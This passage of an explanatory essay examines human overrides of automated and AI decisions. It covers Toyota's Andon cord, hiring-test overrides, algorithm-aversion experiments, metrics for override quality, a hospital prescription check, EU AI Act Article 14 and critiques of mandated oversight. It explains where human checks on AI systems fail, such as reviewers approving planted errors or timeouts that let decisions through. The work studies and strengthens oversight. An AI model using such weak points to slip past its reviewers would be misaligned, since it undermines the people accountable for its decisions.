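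When the time after a pull expires, the line stops unless somebody has solved the problem, whereas a refund goes out at the end of its ten-minute hold unless somebody has objected. The retailer could copy the line's rule with a "query" button. If a clerk pressed it, a senior clerk would have until the end of the hold to look at the refund, and the refund would stay on hold if nobody did. An unsure clerk could then raise a doubt without rejecting a refund that might be correct.

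Even a working cord helps only if someone responds, and a short-staffed plant may have nobody free to do so. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message*, a logistics employee at Hino Motors, a truck maker that Toyota controlled, complained in 2019 that team leaders were usually filling in for missing workers and had no time to lead.

The BBC report attributed Ford's two pulls to "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. Jeffrey Liker, who has written several books on Toyota, told Lean Blog that this was accurate but incomplete. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before opening the plant, and had created team leaders who were free to respond when workers pulled the cord. Its finance department then compared the plant with another that built the same trucks without team leaders, and threatened to abolish the role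 unless it proved its value. Ford later abolished it. Liker believes the approach would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it.

The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the cord itself, since both plants had one and pulling it presumably took about the same effort. The plants differed in their history, how managers treated people who raised problems, and who came when a worker pulled the cord. They probably differed in many other ways too, such as the number of workers and the number of faults to report. The figures also come from a news feature that did not adjust for these differences. They do show that cord use can differ by a factor of 1,000 between two workplaces with similar equipment, which is far more than any improvement to a button is likely to achieve.

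### Whether more overrides help

Toyota's managers wanted workers to pull the cord, but more overrides are not always better. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. New workers stayed about 15% longer after a company introduced the test.

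Managers who often passed over a green applicant for a yellow one made hires who left sooner than other managers' hires. If these managers had noticed good qualities that the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that many of these overrides came from bias or mistakes. The companies didn't randomly assign how often managers overrode the test, so something else about these managers could have driven workers away. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire, although the researchers found no sign that these managers were trading it for more productive workers.

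De-Arteaga and colleagues mention an experiment in which people overrode a machine's predictions even when they were highly reliable. Together with the hiring study, this suggests that the value of an override depends on what the person knows that the machine doesn't. In Allegheny, workers could see correct records where the tool had used wrong ones, whereas a hiring manager mainly had an impression from an interview. The clerk who reads that only the lamp arrived broken is like the Allegheny workers, while a clerk who rejects a refund because the customer sounds dishonest is like the hiring manager.

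Letting people override a model can also make them more willing to use it, apart from any errors they catch. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores, with a bonus for accuracy. People could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which was imperfect but better than most people. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had.

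People who could make adjustments did better on average because more of them used the model. The adjustments did not make the model more accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite this work as evidence that users will knowingly give up some accuracy for control.

Suppose the agent at the refund desk gets 1% of refunds wrong and clerks working by hand get 3% wrong. If clerks can't edit the agent's proposals, they handle half of the refunds themselves, and the overall error rate is 2%. If they can edit, they let the agent propose every refund, and their unnecessary changes raise its error rate to 1.2%. The retailer is better off allowing edits, even though most of them are mistakes. This argument works only where people can refuse to use the system. If an employer requires clerks to use the agent, the case for allowing edits depends on whether the edits themselves improve the agent's decisions.

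Hao-Fei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated the experiment with online workers in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023). They mostly confirmed that people use a model more when they can adjust its output, but had problems reproducing the result. Letting people choose the type of algorithm also helped, but letting them choose its inputs did not. These experiments used short tasks with small bonuses, so they are better evidence of whether people will accept an automated system than of how well they will supervise one for years.

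### Measuring the quality of overrides

An override rate can't distinguish the Allegheny workers from the hiring managers. Three other measures can.

**The share of overrides that were right** is justified overrides divided by all overrides. Someone other than whoever made the override should judge a sample, preferably without knowing what the person or the machine decided. A low share means that people are rejecting good decisions.

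The **share of errors missed** is the number of wrong decisions that nobody overrode, divided by the number of all wrong decisions. It is the hardest of the three to measure because the missed errors are mixed in with thousands of decisions that look fine.

**Time to override** runs from when the system makes or proposes the decision to when the override takes effect. Separately recording when the person first noticed the problem helps show where the delay was. In the Google and Cloudflare outages, what came before the stop took longer than the stop itself, and an overall time would not have shown this.

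The table shows why a retailer would want all three. In each hypothetical case, the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 100 wrong, and clerks override 100 decisions. Each error would lose the retailer $200 if no one overrode it. As before, an override costs $1, and overriding a correct refund costs a further $5. An override after payment recovers half of the loss.

| Refund desk | Override rate | Overrides that were right | Errors missed | Timing | Net saving per day |
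|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 80% | 20% | Before payment | $15,800 |
| B | 1% | 20% | 80% | Before payment | $3,500 |
| C | 1% | 80% | 20% | After payment | $7,800 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the three desks apart. Desk B needs better information or fewer pointless overrides, while desk C needs a longer hold or faster detection.

To estimate how many errors clerks miss, the retailer could audit a random sample of the refunds they let through. At desk A, only 20 of these 9,900 refunds are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about one error and take more than four hours to read. A more practical method is to plant known errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and block the payment if a clerk approves one. If clerks caught 40 of 50 planted errors in a month, their true catch rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. But planted errors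 may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

Some errors can't be measured even with an audit. When an Allegheny worker closes a case, nobody visits the family, so there is usually no way to learn what an investigation would have found. Similarly, a company that rejects a job applicant usually can't learn how that person would have performed. An organisation could have a second person review a random sample of closed cases, but this would only show how often the two people agree.

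At the Shanghai hospital's middle alert level, a doctor who disagreed with the software could give a reason, and an online pharmacist then had 30 seconds to object. If the pharmacist didn't respond in time, the prescription went through, which happened in 295 of 1,384 reviews (21%). Pharmacists objected 220 times, and doctors rejected 60 of those objections. Of those 60 prescriptions, 58 went out. The 30-second limit seems designed to protect doctors' time, though it weakens the check. The hospital didn't measure how many of the prescriptions that went through were harmful, so it is unclear whether this is a good compromise.

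### Article 14 and its dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override the results of systems the Act classes as high-risk, and to stop those systems. Many systems used in recruitment, education and public benefits are in this class. The people overseeing a system must also be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. For the biometric systems that Article 12 singles out, two people with the right training must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

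Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build these systems. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are closer to what the Polish counsellors lacked, since their software already had a control for changing the profile.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

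Article 14 does not set a minimum for the errors overseers must catch or a maximum time for an override. A company could comply on paper with a well-designed button and a training course, and still have overseers who approve nearly everything. Its coverage also has gaps. Poland's profiling tool simply added up points that officials had assigned, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If a court agreed that the tool was such a system, Article 14 would not apply to it, regardless of its effect on people's lives.

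### Whether required oversight works

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. These documents rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do so reliably.

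A second objection follows from this one: if the law permits an algorithm because a person checks it, and that person can't check it properly, the public gets a false sense of security. The requirement also helps governments adopt tools they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision, although that official had the least influence over the design.

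Poland shows how this could happen. The ministry presented counsellors as making the final decision, and they were formally responsible for any bad profile they accepted, but they weren't given the time or information to judge the computer's result. The software also recorded who changed the result, which made it easy to identify a counsellor who had changed a good profile.

Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won approval. This would move the main decision from the official using the system to the institution that chose it.

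The Allegheny study is the best evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Trained workers making serious decisions departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. But they still followed 57% of the mistaken labels, and nobody had shown beforehand that they would do better. The study is compatible with Green's demand for evidence and shows what such evidence might look like.

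Another reply is that oversight fails for reasons that organisations can change. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of human attention and neglected people's working conditions. The article finds that policy, the organisation, their professional role and the technology all influenced the Polish counsellors. The override rate could plausibly have been much higher if the ministry had allowed 20 minutes for each interview, published the scoring and stopped asking for a justification. No office tried this, so the Polish case can't show whether the additional overrides would have been good ones.

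Green's evidence also concerns a particularly hard kind of decision. An official who predicts whether a child is at risk may never learn whether the prediction was right, and reasonable people can disagree about what to do even if they know the answer. By contrast, a refund clerk can read the customer's message and see in 30 seconds that the agent has refunded the wrong item. People should be better at overseeing decisions like this if they read what they approve, but the programmers who approved planted commands often didn't.

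The objection about blame applies to both kinds of decision. If a clerk has half a minute for each refund and catches 80% of the errors, the other 20% result from how the retailer designed the work. The retailer should record them as failures of the process. Before it tells customers that a person checks every doubtful refund, it should also measure how many errors its clerks catch.
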